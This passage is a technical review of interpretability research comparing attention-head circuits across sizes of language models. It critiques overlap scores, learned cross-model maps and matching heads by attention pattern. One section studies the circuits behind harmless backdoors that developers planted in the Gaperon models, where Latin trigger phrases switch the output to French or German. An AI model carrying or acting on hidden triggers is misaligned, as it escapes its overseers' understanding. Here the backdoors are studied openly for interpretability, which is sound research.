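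*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* seems to show the opposite trend. Overlap between its repeated extractions fell from 0.795 in Pythia-70M to 0.385 in Pythia-1.4B. But this is overlap in connections, whereas the checkpoint comparison measures overlap in components, and a head stays in a circuit as long as any one of its connections does. The repeated extractions also used new words each time. So the heads in a large model's circuit may be fairly stable even when the connections are not.

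Individual heads change roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head (4, 6) became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, (5, 9), which raises the logit of the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, lost this behaviour towards the end of training, while head (11, 0) developed it. The model's performance hardly changed. Two checkpoints of one model can therefore have low overlap even though they do the task equally well.

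### Circuit size and model size

Researchers can also compare the number of heads and MLP blocks in these circuits across model sizes. Tigges and colleagues averaged this number over all of a model's checkpoints and correlated the average with model size. If the correlations use all six Pythia sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the p-values are as follows.

| Task | Correlation of circuit size with model size | Two-sided p-value for six models |
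|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| IOI | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Gendered pronouns | 0.60 | 0.21 |

Only the greater-than correlation would be statistically significant at the 5% level. All four correlations are positive, which is some evidence for a general trend, but the tasks use the same six models, so they aren't independent tests.

The IOI correlation is also less reliable because it includes Pythia-70M, which never learns the task and has the smallest circuits. A circuit for a task that a model can't do has little meaning, so this model should probably be excluded from the trend. The averages also include checkpoints from before any of the models could do the tasks.

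Tigges and colleagues interpret the growth as more heads taking on the same role in larger models, rather than each head becoming more specialised. But a circuit could double in size and still make up a smaller share of a larger model.

### Testing the algorithm instead of the addresses

Neither the checkpoint overlap nor the circuit size shows whether models of different sizes do IOI in the same way. For this, Tigges and colleagues ran a separate test that depends on what heads do and not on where they are. They first worked out the IOI circuit of the fully trained Pythia-160M by path patching, as Wang and colleagues had done for GPT-2 small. They then asked how much of the effect at each stage comes from heads with the expected role. If $e_h$ is the effect of patching the route from head $h$ to the next stage, the score is

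$$R = \frac{\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{role}} |e_h|}{\sum_{\text{all } h} |e_h|}.$$

| Heads with the expected role | Next stage | How a head qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers and copy-suppression heads | Logits | Scores over 10% on a test of copying or of suppressing words the model already predicts |
| S-inhibition heads | Name movers | Ablating its signal lowers the logit difference and shifts the name movers' attention from the correct name to the repeated one |
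| Induction and duplicate-token heads | S-inhibition heads | Has an above-average induction or duplicate-token score, confirmed by inspecting its attention |

The copying test, for example, works without reference to layers. The researchers pass a name through the head's value and output matrices, as if the head were attending only to that name, and check whether the name is among the five tokens whose logits rise most. The copy score is the share of examples in which the name is among those five.

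The ratios were generally above 50% in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the heads that write to the logits. They stayed roughly level after the circuit formed, even as individual heads joined and left it. These ratios are the main evidence that the IOI algorithm is similar across Pythia's sizes. They are better evidence of this than any overlap score because a head contributes to the ratio regardless of its position in the model.

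The test is less demanding at its last stage because many heads could be above average on at least one of two scores. The paper doesn't report what ratio a random selection of heads would reach. This stage also pools two roles, which can hide a difference between models. The ratio can be high in every model even though the circuit in Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads and the circuits in the larger models do.

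These roles also emerged at similar points in training across sizes. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in all the models, during or shortly before the improvement in IOI performance. But the Pythia models share their architecture and training data, so these results may not carry over to other families. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks might allow a greater variety of algorithms.

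### Overlap between languages and between tasks

Two circuits from the same checkpoint can also perform different tasks. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compares two closely related behaviours in Gaperon, a family of language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers planted harmless backdoors during training. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

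To find the heads that respond to each phrase, the researchers built prompts from 1,000 English passages followed by either the real phrase or a fake Latin phrase of the same length. They replaced one head's output in a fake-phrase prompt with its average output over the real-phrase prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the first token of the French or German continuation. They kept the ten heads with the largest effects for each language.

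The French and German lists shared three heads in the 1B model, five in the 8B model and six in the 24B model. All three counts are far above the overlap expected by chance, which is below 0.01 in each model. The researchers suggest that larger models use more of the same heads to handle the two triggers.

The evidence for a trend is weak. The overlap differs by a single head between the 8B and 24B models, and there is one model of each size. The low figure for the 1B model may reflect poor measurement, because its scores for the French trigger were very noisy. In the same model, the average outputs of the head most involved in both the trigger and ordinary French had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 between the two situations, compared with 0.37 to 0.80 for the other combinations of model and language.

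Merullo and colleagues found overlap moving in the opposite direction when they compared IOI with Colored Objects in GPT-2. A Colored Objects prompt lists three objects of different colours and asks for the colour of one. In GPT-2 medium, the two circuits shared 25 of the 32 heads found in either, a Jaccard overlap of 0.78. The main difference was that Colored Objects used three "content gatherer" heads to direct the name movers towards the right answer, while IOI used inhibition heads to direct them away from the wrong one.

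For GPT-2 large and XL, they patched only the direct routes to the logits and compared the ten strongest heads for each task.

| Model | Circuits compared | Shared heads out of ten | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaperon 1B | French and German triggers | 3 | 0.18 |
| Gaperon 8B | French and German triggers | 5 | 0.33 |
| Gaperon 24B | French and German triggers | 6 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 large | IOI and Colored Objects | 5 | 0.33 |
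| GPT-2 XL | IOI and Colored Objects | 0 | 0 |

The 0.78 figure for GPT-2 medium doesn't belong in this series because it covers the whole circuit, whereas the ten-head lists leave out the earlier heads, such as those that detect repeated words.

Researchers can compare layer numbers directly within one model, and in XL the heads for the two tasks also tend to be in different layers. The average layer is 37.5 for the ten IOI heads and 30.4 for the ten Colored Objects heads. In GPT-2 large, the averages are 26.0 and 24.3.

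However, an overlap of zero overstates how separate the tasks are in XL. When Merullo and colleagues checked what the ten IOI heads do during Colored Objects, they found that four act as mover heads on both tasks and one acts as a negative mover on both, although none of these five is among the ten strongest heads for Colored Objects. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a larger network has more ways to reach the same answer, so two tasks are less likely to depend most on exactly the same heads.

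### Ten heads or 5% of heads

The ten-head cutoff could also have caused the drop to zero. Ten heads are 6.9% of the heads in GPT-2 small but only 0.8% in GPT-2 XL, so a fixed count becomes stricter as models grow. *Translation Heads* instead uses a fixed percentage for Google's Gemma-3 models.

That paper looks for heads involved in two parts of translation, choosing the right language and preserving the meaning. The researchers gave the models example translations and corrupted them by either mixing up the target languages or pairing each sentence with an unrelated one in the correct language. They then measured how much each head's normal output undid the effect of the corruption. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the top 5% of heads for language and the top 5% for meaning had a Jaccard overlap of 0.13, so each list shared about 23% of its heads with the other.

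The paper describes the two sets as mostly separate. However, it counts 1,024 heads, so the top 5% is about 51 heads, and only 5 to 10 stand out clearly. Most heads in each set therefore have small effects, and the overlap would be much the same whether the strongest heads were entirely separate or largely shared.

A simple calculation for two hypothetical cases shows how either cutoff can create a trend. In the first case, each of two tasks depends on eight heads in every model, the tasks share six of these, and all other heads rank below them in random order. In the second, each task depends on 5% of the model's heads, the tasks share 60% of these, and the order in which one task ranks its heads is unrelated to the other's.

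| What the tasks depend on | Cutoff | Overlap in GPT-2 medium | Overlap in GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight heads at every size | Top ten | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Eight heads at every size | Top 5% | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 5% of the heads | Top ten | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 5% of the heads | Top 5% | 0.43 | 0.43 |

In both cases, the true degree of sharing is the same in the two models. The cutoff that matches the circuit's growth gives a constant overlap, while the other cutoff makes tasks look more separate in larger models. Under the second assumption, the two top-ten lists in XL would have no heads in common about a third of the time. The result for GPT-2 XL is therefore compatible with two circuits that share most of their heads.

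Researchers don't usually know in advance how a circuit grows with model size. At most ten heads stood out in the Gaperon experiments, which supports using a fixed count there, though *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* acknowledges that ten may not suit every model size. The growth of circuits in Pythia supports a cutoff that lets the number of heads rise. A performance threshold, like the 80% that Tigges and colleagues used, avoids this choice because each model's behaviour determines the size of its circuit. Where that takes too much compute, researchers can measure the overlap at several cutoffs and check whether the trend holds.

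### What shared components show

It is tempting to conclude from a high overlap that two tasks use the same algorithm. Li and Subramani tested a simpler explanation, that circuits share components which the model needs for almost anything. For each of six tasks, they ablated the task's own circuit and measured the drop in accuracy, then did the same with the circuits for the other five. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap is

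$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B.$$

A gap near zero means that a task's own circuit matters no more to it than any other task's circuit does. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 points with relevance patching, the other scoring method. Ablating a circuit generally did more damage than ablating a random set of components of the same size and type, so the circuits do contain important components, but those components are about equally important to unrelated tasks. Replacing components with their average outputs instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

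They also split each pair of circuits into the components that both tasks share and those that only one uses. Ablating the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. For addition, ablating the components outside the shared part removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. A circuit can therefore contain a part specific to its task, but the overlap score alone doesn't show whether it does.

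These results apply more to circuits that include MLP blocks than to lists of attention heads. MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma-2 models. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads, (4, 10), attends mostly to the start-of-text token, which suggests that it has little to do with any particular task.

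In the Pythia study, the researchers used EAP-IG to find circuits that include MLP blocks as well as attention heads. Some of the overlap between checkpoints may therefore come from general-purpose components that stay in place throughout training. Comparing circuits for different tasks at the same checkpoint would help show how much of the overlap does. Li and Subramani's experiments can't show whether this general-purpose part grows with model size, because all five of their main models have between 2 and 4 billion parameters.

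Overlap between unrelated tasks can look low for a similar reason. In GPT-2 medium, Merullo and colleagues found that only 3 of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit also belong to the IOI circuit. But nine of the 18 are MLP blocks, which could not have matched because the IOI circuit contains only attention heads. Among the other nine, all attention heads, the overlap is a third. The three shared heads are induction heads, which respond to repeated text in many tasks.

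Shared heads that matter for two behaviours may still not be necessary for either. In Gaperon, the heads that respond to the French trigger overlap with those that respond to ordinary French text. Ablating the shared heads in the 8B and 24B models barely changed how well the models predicted French, but the same experiment with German clearly made German predictions worse. The researchers think that the large amount of French in the training data gave the models other ways to produce it.

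*Have Faith in Faithfulness*, which introduced EAP-IG, gives another reason not to rely on overlap. Circuits from EAP-IG and from an earlier version of the method both overlapped strongly with those from direct patching experiments, but the earlier version's circuits were less faithful. Hanna and colleagues conclude that researchers comparing mechanisms should measure faithfulness rather than overlap.

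High overlap can be misleading, because a few missing heads can matter. Removing the four S-inhibition heads from the 26-head IOI circuit in GPT-2 small leaves a circuit that overlaps with the original by 22/26, or 0.85, but the name movers would no longer receive the signal that turns their attention away from the repeated name. Low overlap can be just as misleading. Circuits from repeated extractions in Pythia-1.4B worked about equally well despite an average overlap of only 0.385.

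Functional overlap, which measures how well one task's circuit performs another task, can replace Jaccard overlap in the within-model design. Researchers can compute it separately at each model size and compare the percentages. The comparison would still need a control, because a circuit that includes most of a model will do well on any task.

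## Llama-3 1B and 3B: learned and behaviour-based matching in place of coordinates

Llama-3 1B has 16 layers of 32 attention heads (512 in total), and Llama-3 3B has 28 layers of 24 (672 in total). Rescaling coordinates would therefore mean mapping 16 layers onto 28 and 32 head numbers onto 24. Researchers can avoid coordinates by training a map from one model's components to the other's, comparing attention patterns, or running the same causal tests in both models.

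### A map trained on the larger model's behaviour

In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a map that uses importance scores from a small model to predict which components matter in a larger one. The components are attention heads and MLP blocks, 528 in the 1B model and 700 in the 3B model. The method has five steps.

1. Score every component of the small model on a task. The main scoring method is a version of EAP-IG that scores whole components instead of connections. The scores form a row of numbers, $s$.
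2. Multiply the scores by an alignment matrix $W$ with 528 rows and 700 columns: $\hat{s} = sW$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ sets how much the importance of component $i$ in the small model adds to the predicted importance of component $j$ in the large one.
3. Convert each predicted score to a number between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function, $m_j = \sigma(\hat{s}_j)$. These numbers form a soft mask over the large model's components.
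4. Run the large model on a normal prompt and on an altered one, and mix each component's two activations: $\tilde{A}_j = m_j A_j^{\text{clean}} + (1-m_j) A_j^{\text{corrupt}}$.
5. Compare the resulting predictions with the model's normal ones, and adjust $W$ to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{KL}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{mixed}}) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{700}\sum_{j=1}^{700} m_j.$$

The first term measures how far the mixed run's probabilities are from the normal ones. The second penalises large mask values, because otherwise $W$ could reduce the first term to nearly zero by keeping every component. Training $W$ doesn't require a known circuit in the large model, but it takes many runs of that model, so the method saves work only when researchers reuse $W$ for further tasks.

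The clean activations in step 4 come from a separate run on the normal prompt. A component with a mask value of 1 therefore outputs its normal value even if everything before it is corrupted, so removing the earlier heads it usually depends on adds little to the loss. This could hurt the method on IOI, where the name movers can't work without a chain of earlier heads.

### Results on six tasks

To test a prediction, Shao and colleagues rank the large model's components by predicted score, keep the top few per cent, and measure faithfulness. Faithfulness is 0 when performance is no better than with every component corrupted, and 1 when it equals the full model's. They repeat the measurement at several circuit sizes and report the area under the curve of faithfulness against the share of components kept.

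The table gives these areas for Llama-3 3B, with Llama-3 1B as the source. "Held-out" means $W$ was trained on the other five tasks.

| Task | Direct scoring of the 3B model | Map, trained on the same task | Map, held-out task | Map with scrambled source scores | Depth rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Multiple choice | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
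| Addition | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An untrained random $W$ also scores 0.25 on every task, which is probably the score of a ranking that recovers nothing. If the tested circuit sizes jump from 50% of the components to 100%, and faithfulness is 0 up to 50% and 1 for the full model, the area under the straight lines joining the points is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.25$.

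Direct scoring is therefore a poor reference in this model. Shao and colleagues label it an upper bound, but on IOI and the two arithmetic tasks it is barely better than a random ranking. The map beats it on four of the six held-out tasks, but by a large margin only on the two arithmetic tasks, where direct scoring found almost nothing.

They explain this by saying that scoring methods work better on small models, so the 1B model provides a cleaner signal. But in their own Llama results, direct scoring works better on the larger models, averaging 0.31 over the six tasks in the 1B model, 0.38 in the 3B model and 0.73 in the 8B model.

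The held-out tasks also differ in how closely they resemble the training tasks. When addition is held out, the training tasks include subtraction, and when either set of science questions is held out, they include the other. IOI is the only task with no closely related task in training, and it has the lowest held-out score, 0.31.

### What the depth rule tests

The depth rule sets $W$ from the architecture, without training. Each layer of the small model splits its scores between the two layers of the large model closest to it in relative depth, $\ell/(L-1)$. Layer 8 of the 1B model corresponds to layer 14.4 of the 3B model, so 60% of its score would go to layer 14 and 40% to layer 15.

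The rule uses only a component's depth and whether it is a head or an MLP block, so all 24 heads in layer 14 presumably get the same predicted score. A ranking based on these scores adds heads a whole layer at a time. A circuit with half of the components would then keep about half of the layers and corrupt the rest, and the model would fail at most tasks, wherever their important heads are.

Splitting the scores may also distort the ranking. Layers 0, 9, 18 and 27 of the 3B model each line up exactly with a layer of the 1B model and would get that layer's full score, while layer 1 would get only a fifth of a layer's score.

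The result of 0.25 therefore shows that average scores for layers aren't enough to pick out a circuit. It isn't evidence that the important heads sit at different relative depths in the two models, so it doesn't settle whether deeper models stretch the same computation evenly over their layers. A fairer test, which Shao and colleagues don't report, would train $W$ in the usual way but allow nonzero entries only between layers at similar relative depths. If this restricted map did as well as the unrestricted one, relative depth would be a good guide to a head's layer. Researchers could also calculate, for each layer of the small model, the average relative depth of the components to which the trained $W$ gives the most weight, which Shao and colleagues don't report either.

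### Does the map match components?

A good result for a map trained and tested on the same task is weak evidence of a correspondence. For any nonzero scores $s$ and any desired prediction $v$, the matrix $W = s^{\top}v/(ss^{\top})$ gives $sW = v$. Training on one task can therefore find a good mask for the large model whatever the small model's scores are. The held-out results are more informative because they test the map on scores it was not fitted to.

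Shao and colleagues checked that the held-out results depend on the small model. Scrambling the small model's scores before applying the trained map lowered the result on every task. Shuffling the columns of $W$ also lowered every result, to between 0.25 and 0.30.

Neither check rules out the simpler explanation that the map returns much the same generally useful components for every task, like those Li and Subramani found in circuits for unrelated tasks. If the small model's scores are similar across all six tasks, the trained map's predictions will be too. Scrambling the scores destroys this shared pattern along with anything specific to the task. A better control would give the map the IOI scores and test its prediction on subtraction. If the result were still close to 0.49, the map would not be transferring a subtraction circuit.

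The arithmetic results make this explanation more plausible. Direct scoring in the 1B model gets only 0.25 on both addition and subtraction, so those scores don't identify a working circuit even in the model they come from. Yet the map uses them to make predictions that reach 0.51 and 0.49 in the 3B model. The scores might contain useful information that a simple ranking misses, but the map could also have learned from the other arithmetic task which components matter for arithmetic.

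Two further experiments show that the form of the map matters. Replacing the matrix with a small neural network raised the average from 0.38 to 0.50 when the map was trained and tested on the same task, but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.32 on held-out tasks. A more flexible map seems to fit its training tasks better without capturing more of what the models share. Training the matrix to predict the large model's direct scores, instead of its behaviour, gave only 0.31 on held-out tasks, which is unsurprising because those direct scores themselves average only 0.38.

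### Larger gaps, Qwen2.5 and GPT-2

Shao and colleagues report that transfer weakens as the difference in size grows, and that it is weaker in Qwen2.5 than in Llama. They measure transfer as the map's score divided by the direct score. This ratio overstates weak results, because a random ranking with a score of 0.25 would count as recovering 29% of a direct score of 0.87. The last column below gives the ratio after subtracting the random baseline from both scores.

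| Small → large model | Direct scoring, average | Map on held-out tasks, average | Simple ratio | Ratio after subtracting the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B → 3B | 0.38 | 0.44 | 116% | 146% |
| Llama-3 1B → 8B | 0.73 | 0.46 | 63% | 44% |
| Llama-3 3B → 8B | 0.73 | 0.38 | 52% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.82 | 0.29 | 35% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B → 3B | 0.87 | 0.29 | 33% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B → 3B | 0.87 | 0.31 | 36% | 8% |

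In Llama, the ratio falls because direct scoring works much better in the 8B model. The map's score hardly changes between the 3B and 8B targets (0.44 and 0.46). The 1B model is a better source for the 8B model than the 3B model is, although the 3B model is closer in size. In Qwen2.5, almost nothing transfers at any size gap. The 0.5B and 1.5B models have nearly the same number of components (360 and 364), so a large difference in size can't explain the poor transfer.

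Shared ancestry might explain some of the difference between the families, since the 1B and 3B Llama models both derive from the 8B model. Shao and colleagues instead suggest that Qwen2.5 has less compatible components or noisier scores. Both explanations could be true.

Results in the paper's appendix contradict its claim that the map beats simple baselines in every case. On multiple choice in Qwen2.5, scrambled source scores did better than the map's best result in seven of nine combinations of model pair and scoring method. In one combination, the scrambled scores reached 0.60 and the map reached 0.36. The test set has only 50 questions, so some of this may be noise, but a real correspondence would not give scrambled scores an average advantage.

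Shao and colleagues report that mapping from a large model to a small one is often easier than the reverse. When trained on the same task, the map from 3B to 1B averaged 0.46 and the map from 1B to 3B averaged 0.38. On held-out tasks, both maps averaged 0.44.

The map fails on IOI in GPT-2 small and medium. Direct scoring of the medium model gives 1.42 (a circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that work against the right answer), while the map gives 0.25 when IOI is held out and 0.22 when it is trained on IOI. Yet Merullo and colleagues found the same main roles in both models by path patching, so a failed map doesn't show that two models lack a common circuit. The held-out failure may be because direct scoring finds nothing in GPT-2 medium on any of the other five tasks, which leaves little to train the map on, but that doesn't explain why the map also fails when trained on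 IOI itself.

### Matching heads by attention pattern

Two heads might be counterparts if they attend to the same places in the same text. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* is an early example of matching on this basis. For each head in one layer, its researchers found the most similar head in a layer of another model, and then averaged over the heads of the first layer:

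$$\text{sim}(\ell,\ell') = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}\max_{h'}\, \text{corr}\big(A^{(\ell,h)}, A^{(\ell',h')}\big).$$

They tried three measures of similarity between attention matrices. Averaging gives one figure per pair of layers, so a few closely matched heads can go unnoticed among many poor matches.

Models with different tokenizers split the same sentence into different numbers of pieces, so their attention matrices have different sizes. The researchers solved this by merging the pieces into words. They added up the attention to a word's pieces and averaged the attention from them, so the attention from each word still sums to 1.

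When layers in GPT-2 small and medium were compared by their best-matching pairs of heads, nearly all of them looked alike, except the lowest ones. A head may therefore have many almost equally good matches at very different depths. When the researchers compared the attention of whole layers instead, layers at the same relative depth stood out as similar under some measures. So attention patterns can be used to align layers roughly, but the choice of head remains uncertain.

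Zhao, Li and Zhao (2025), in *IAM*, used head matching to make large models run faster. Their method copies attention patterns from a small Qwen2 model into Qwen2-72B, which then doesn't have to compute those patterns itself. For head $i$ of the large model, it picks the head of the small model with the highest cosine similarity:

$$f(i) = \arg\max_j \frac{\operatorname{Tr}(A_i^{\top}A'_j)}{\lVert A_i\rVert\,\lVert A'_j\rVert}.$$

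The similarity of the best matches averaged 0.954 between Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-72B, but only 0.568 between Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-72B. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in training and architecture. But the Llama model is also smaller than Qwen2-7B, and it uses a different tokenizer, so they had to line up the two sets of tokens first. The comparison doesn't separate these possible causes.

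The 0.954 figure is also less impressive than it looks, because each head is matched to the best of hundreds of candidates. Zhao and colleagues show average attention matrices for four Qwen2 models, and the matrices look very similar. But each one averages over every head in every layer, so they would look alike even if no individual head had a counterpart.

The matches are far from one-to-one. Zhao and colleagues matched the 5,120 heads in Qwen2-72B to 360 attention matrices in Qwen2-0.5B. The matrix matched most often was the usual best match for more than 1,200 heads, nearly a quarter of those in the larger model. A head that mostly attends to the first token could easily match this many, though Zhao and colleagues don't identify what this one does. This is a serious problem for comparing circuits, because 1,200 heads can't all be counterparts of a single head in the smaller model in any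 useful sense. One-to-one assignment would prevent it but leave most of the larger model's heads unmatched.

The copying experiment gives better evidence than the similarities because it tests whether the large model still works with its matched patterns. Zhao and colleagues replaced the patterns in the second half of Qwen2-72B and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity rose from 8.5 to 11.2 with patterns from Qwen2-7B and to 13.2 with patterns from Qwen2-0.5B. When they picked partners by Pearson correlation instead of cosine similarity, it rose to 145 or more. The choice of partner clearly matters, and two reasonable similarity measures can lead to very different partners.

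In Qwen2-72B, however, replacing the layers most similar to the smaller model's did more damage than replacing the last layers. Patterns in the first half of the model were generally closer to the smaller model's, and Zhao and colleagues think that errors from early replacements build up through the later layers. Changing late layers may also do less damage in general, as Csordás and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 70B. If so, good performance after replacing them is weak evidence that the matches are right.

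Attention patterns also don't show what a head writes, so matching by attention alone could pair a name mover in one model with a negative name mover in another, even though their effects are opposite. Comparing each head's effect on the logits as well would distinguish them.

### Matching heads by role and causal test

A role-based comparison looks for heads that pass the same tests in each model. Bhardia and colleagues did this for number comparison in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, all at least 98% accurate on the task. They first patched every head, using pairs of prompts in which the two numbers swap places.

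They then tested whether the strongest heads compute the answer or pass on one computed earlier. For each model, they took the head's output and the residual stream entering its layer, reduced each to its two main directions of variation, and checked whether "yes" and "no" prompts formed separate groups. If the groups are separate in the output but mixed in the input, the head probably computed the answer. They also added multiples of the output's main direction to the head's output. This shifted the model's preference between "yes" and "no" roughly in proportion to the amount added, which shows that the direction affects the answer.

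| Model | Strongest head | Relative depth, $\ell/(L-1)$ | Answer visible in the layer's input | Strongest earlier head feeding it (effect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | (17, 1) | 0.63 | No | (15, 9) (0.25) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | (24, 5) | 0.69 | No | (20, 12) (0.15) |
| Qwen3-4B | (22, 5) | 0.63 | No | Unclear |
| Qwen2.5-7B | (18, 15) | 0.67 | No | (0, 3) (0.04) |
| Llama 3 8B | (15, 4) | 0.48 | Yes | Not tested |
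| Gemma 2 9B | (25, 8) | 0.61 | Yes | Not tested |

Gemma's strongest head is at a relative depth of 0.61, almost the same as in the two Qwen3 models, but it doesn't have the same role as the Qwen heads, because the answer is already partly visible in Gemma's residual stream by layer 18, seven layers earlier. A rule based on depth would match these heads despite this difference.

The test for whether the answer is already present could be stronger, because the two directions in which a residual stream varies most may not carry the answer, especially in the middle of a large model. A classifier trained to separate the two groups might find the answer earlier in the Qwen models too.

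Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the circuit's structure is consistent across the Qwen models, but their path-patching results support this less well than the head scores do. In Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-3B, a head two to four layers earlier has a clear effect on the strongest head. In Qwen2.5-7B, the largest such effect comes from layer 0 and is much smaller. For Qwen3-4B, the published connections involve head (22, 6) instead of (22, 5), and the largest effect on that head is below 0.01. So all four models have a head that seems to write the answer, but only two clearly share the connection that leads to it.

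Matching by role requires a list of roles and a test for each one. Researchers usually get the list from one well-studied model, so they can miss heads in the larger model that do something new. Both models must also be able to do the task. A shared tokenizer matters less than for matching attention patterns, since each model can run its own version of the test, but the important words in the prompts must be identifiable in both. For example, the second number's first digit is at token position 7 in Llama 3 8B and position 9 in Qwen2.5-7B.

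### From matched heads to an overlap score

The output of each method determines how researchers can turn it into an overlap score.

| Method | Output | What to score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned map | A predicted importance for every component of the larger model | Overlap between the predicted circuit and one found directly in the same model |
| Attention patterns | A similarity for every pair of heads | Matched pairs with both heads in their model's circuit |
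| Role and causal test | Groups of heads with the same role | Heads that can be paired within each role |

The learned map brings both circuits into one model, so their heads' addresses can be compared. If the predicted and direct circuits each contain 30 of the 3B model's 672 heads and share 10, their Jaccard overlap is 10/50, or 0.20, with about 0.02 expected by chance. But this score is meaningful only if the direct circuit is faithful. On subtraction, where direct scoring of the 3B model gets 0.25, low overlap could mean that the predicted circuit is better than the direct one.

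For attention patterns, the first step is a one-to-one assignment between all the heads of the two models, including those outside the circuits. Let $P$ be the resulting set of pairs, and let $A$ and $B$ be the two circuits. The number of shared heads, which gives the Jaccard overlap, is

$$a = \big|\{(h,g) \in P : h \in A,\ g \in B\}\big|.$$

Suppose the circuits have 20 heads in Llama-3 1B and 30 in Llama-3 3B, every head in the 1B model has a partner, and eight pairs have both heads in their circuits. The overlap is 8/42, or 0.19. Randomly chosen heads would produce $20 \times 30/672$, or 0.9, such pairs on average, for an overlap of about 0.02. The highest possible overlap is 20/30, or 0.67, because the circuits differ in size. Researchers should match the heads on ordinary text rather than on the prompts used to find the circuits, so that the matching doesn't itself create part of the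 overlap.

When heads are matched by role, each role adds the smaller of the two circuits' head counts to the total number of shared heads. If one circuit has three name movers and the other has nine, that role contributes three. Broad roles and lenient tests can easily inflate the total because they produce more pairs. A useful control is to apply the same tests to random heads from the same layers and count how many pass.

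Researchers can test any of these methods on a base model and its fine-tuned version, where they already know which heads correspond because the numbering is the same. They shuffle the heads within each layer of the fine-tuned model, run the matching, and count how many heads it pairs correctly. A method that fails this test is unlikely to work on models of different sizes, but one that passes may still fail on them, because fine-tuned heads usually stay much closer to their originals than separately trained heads are to each other.
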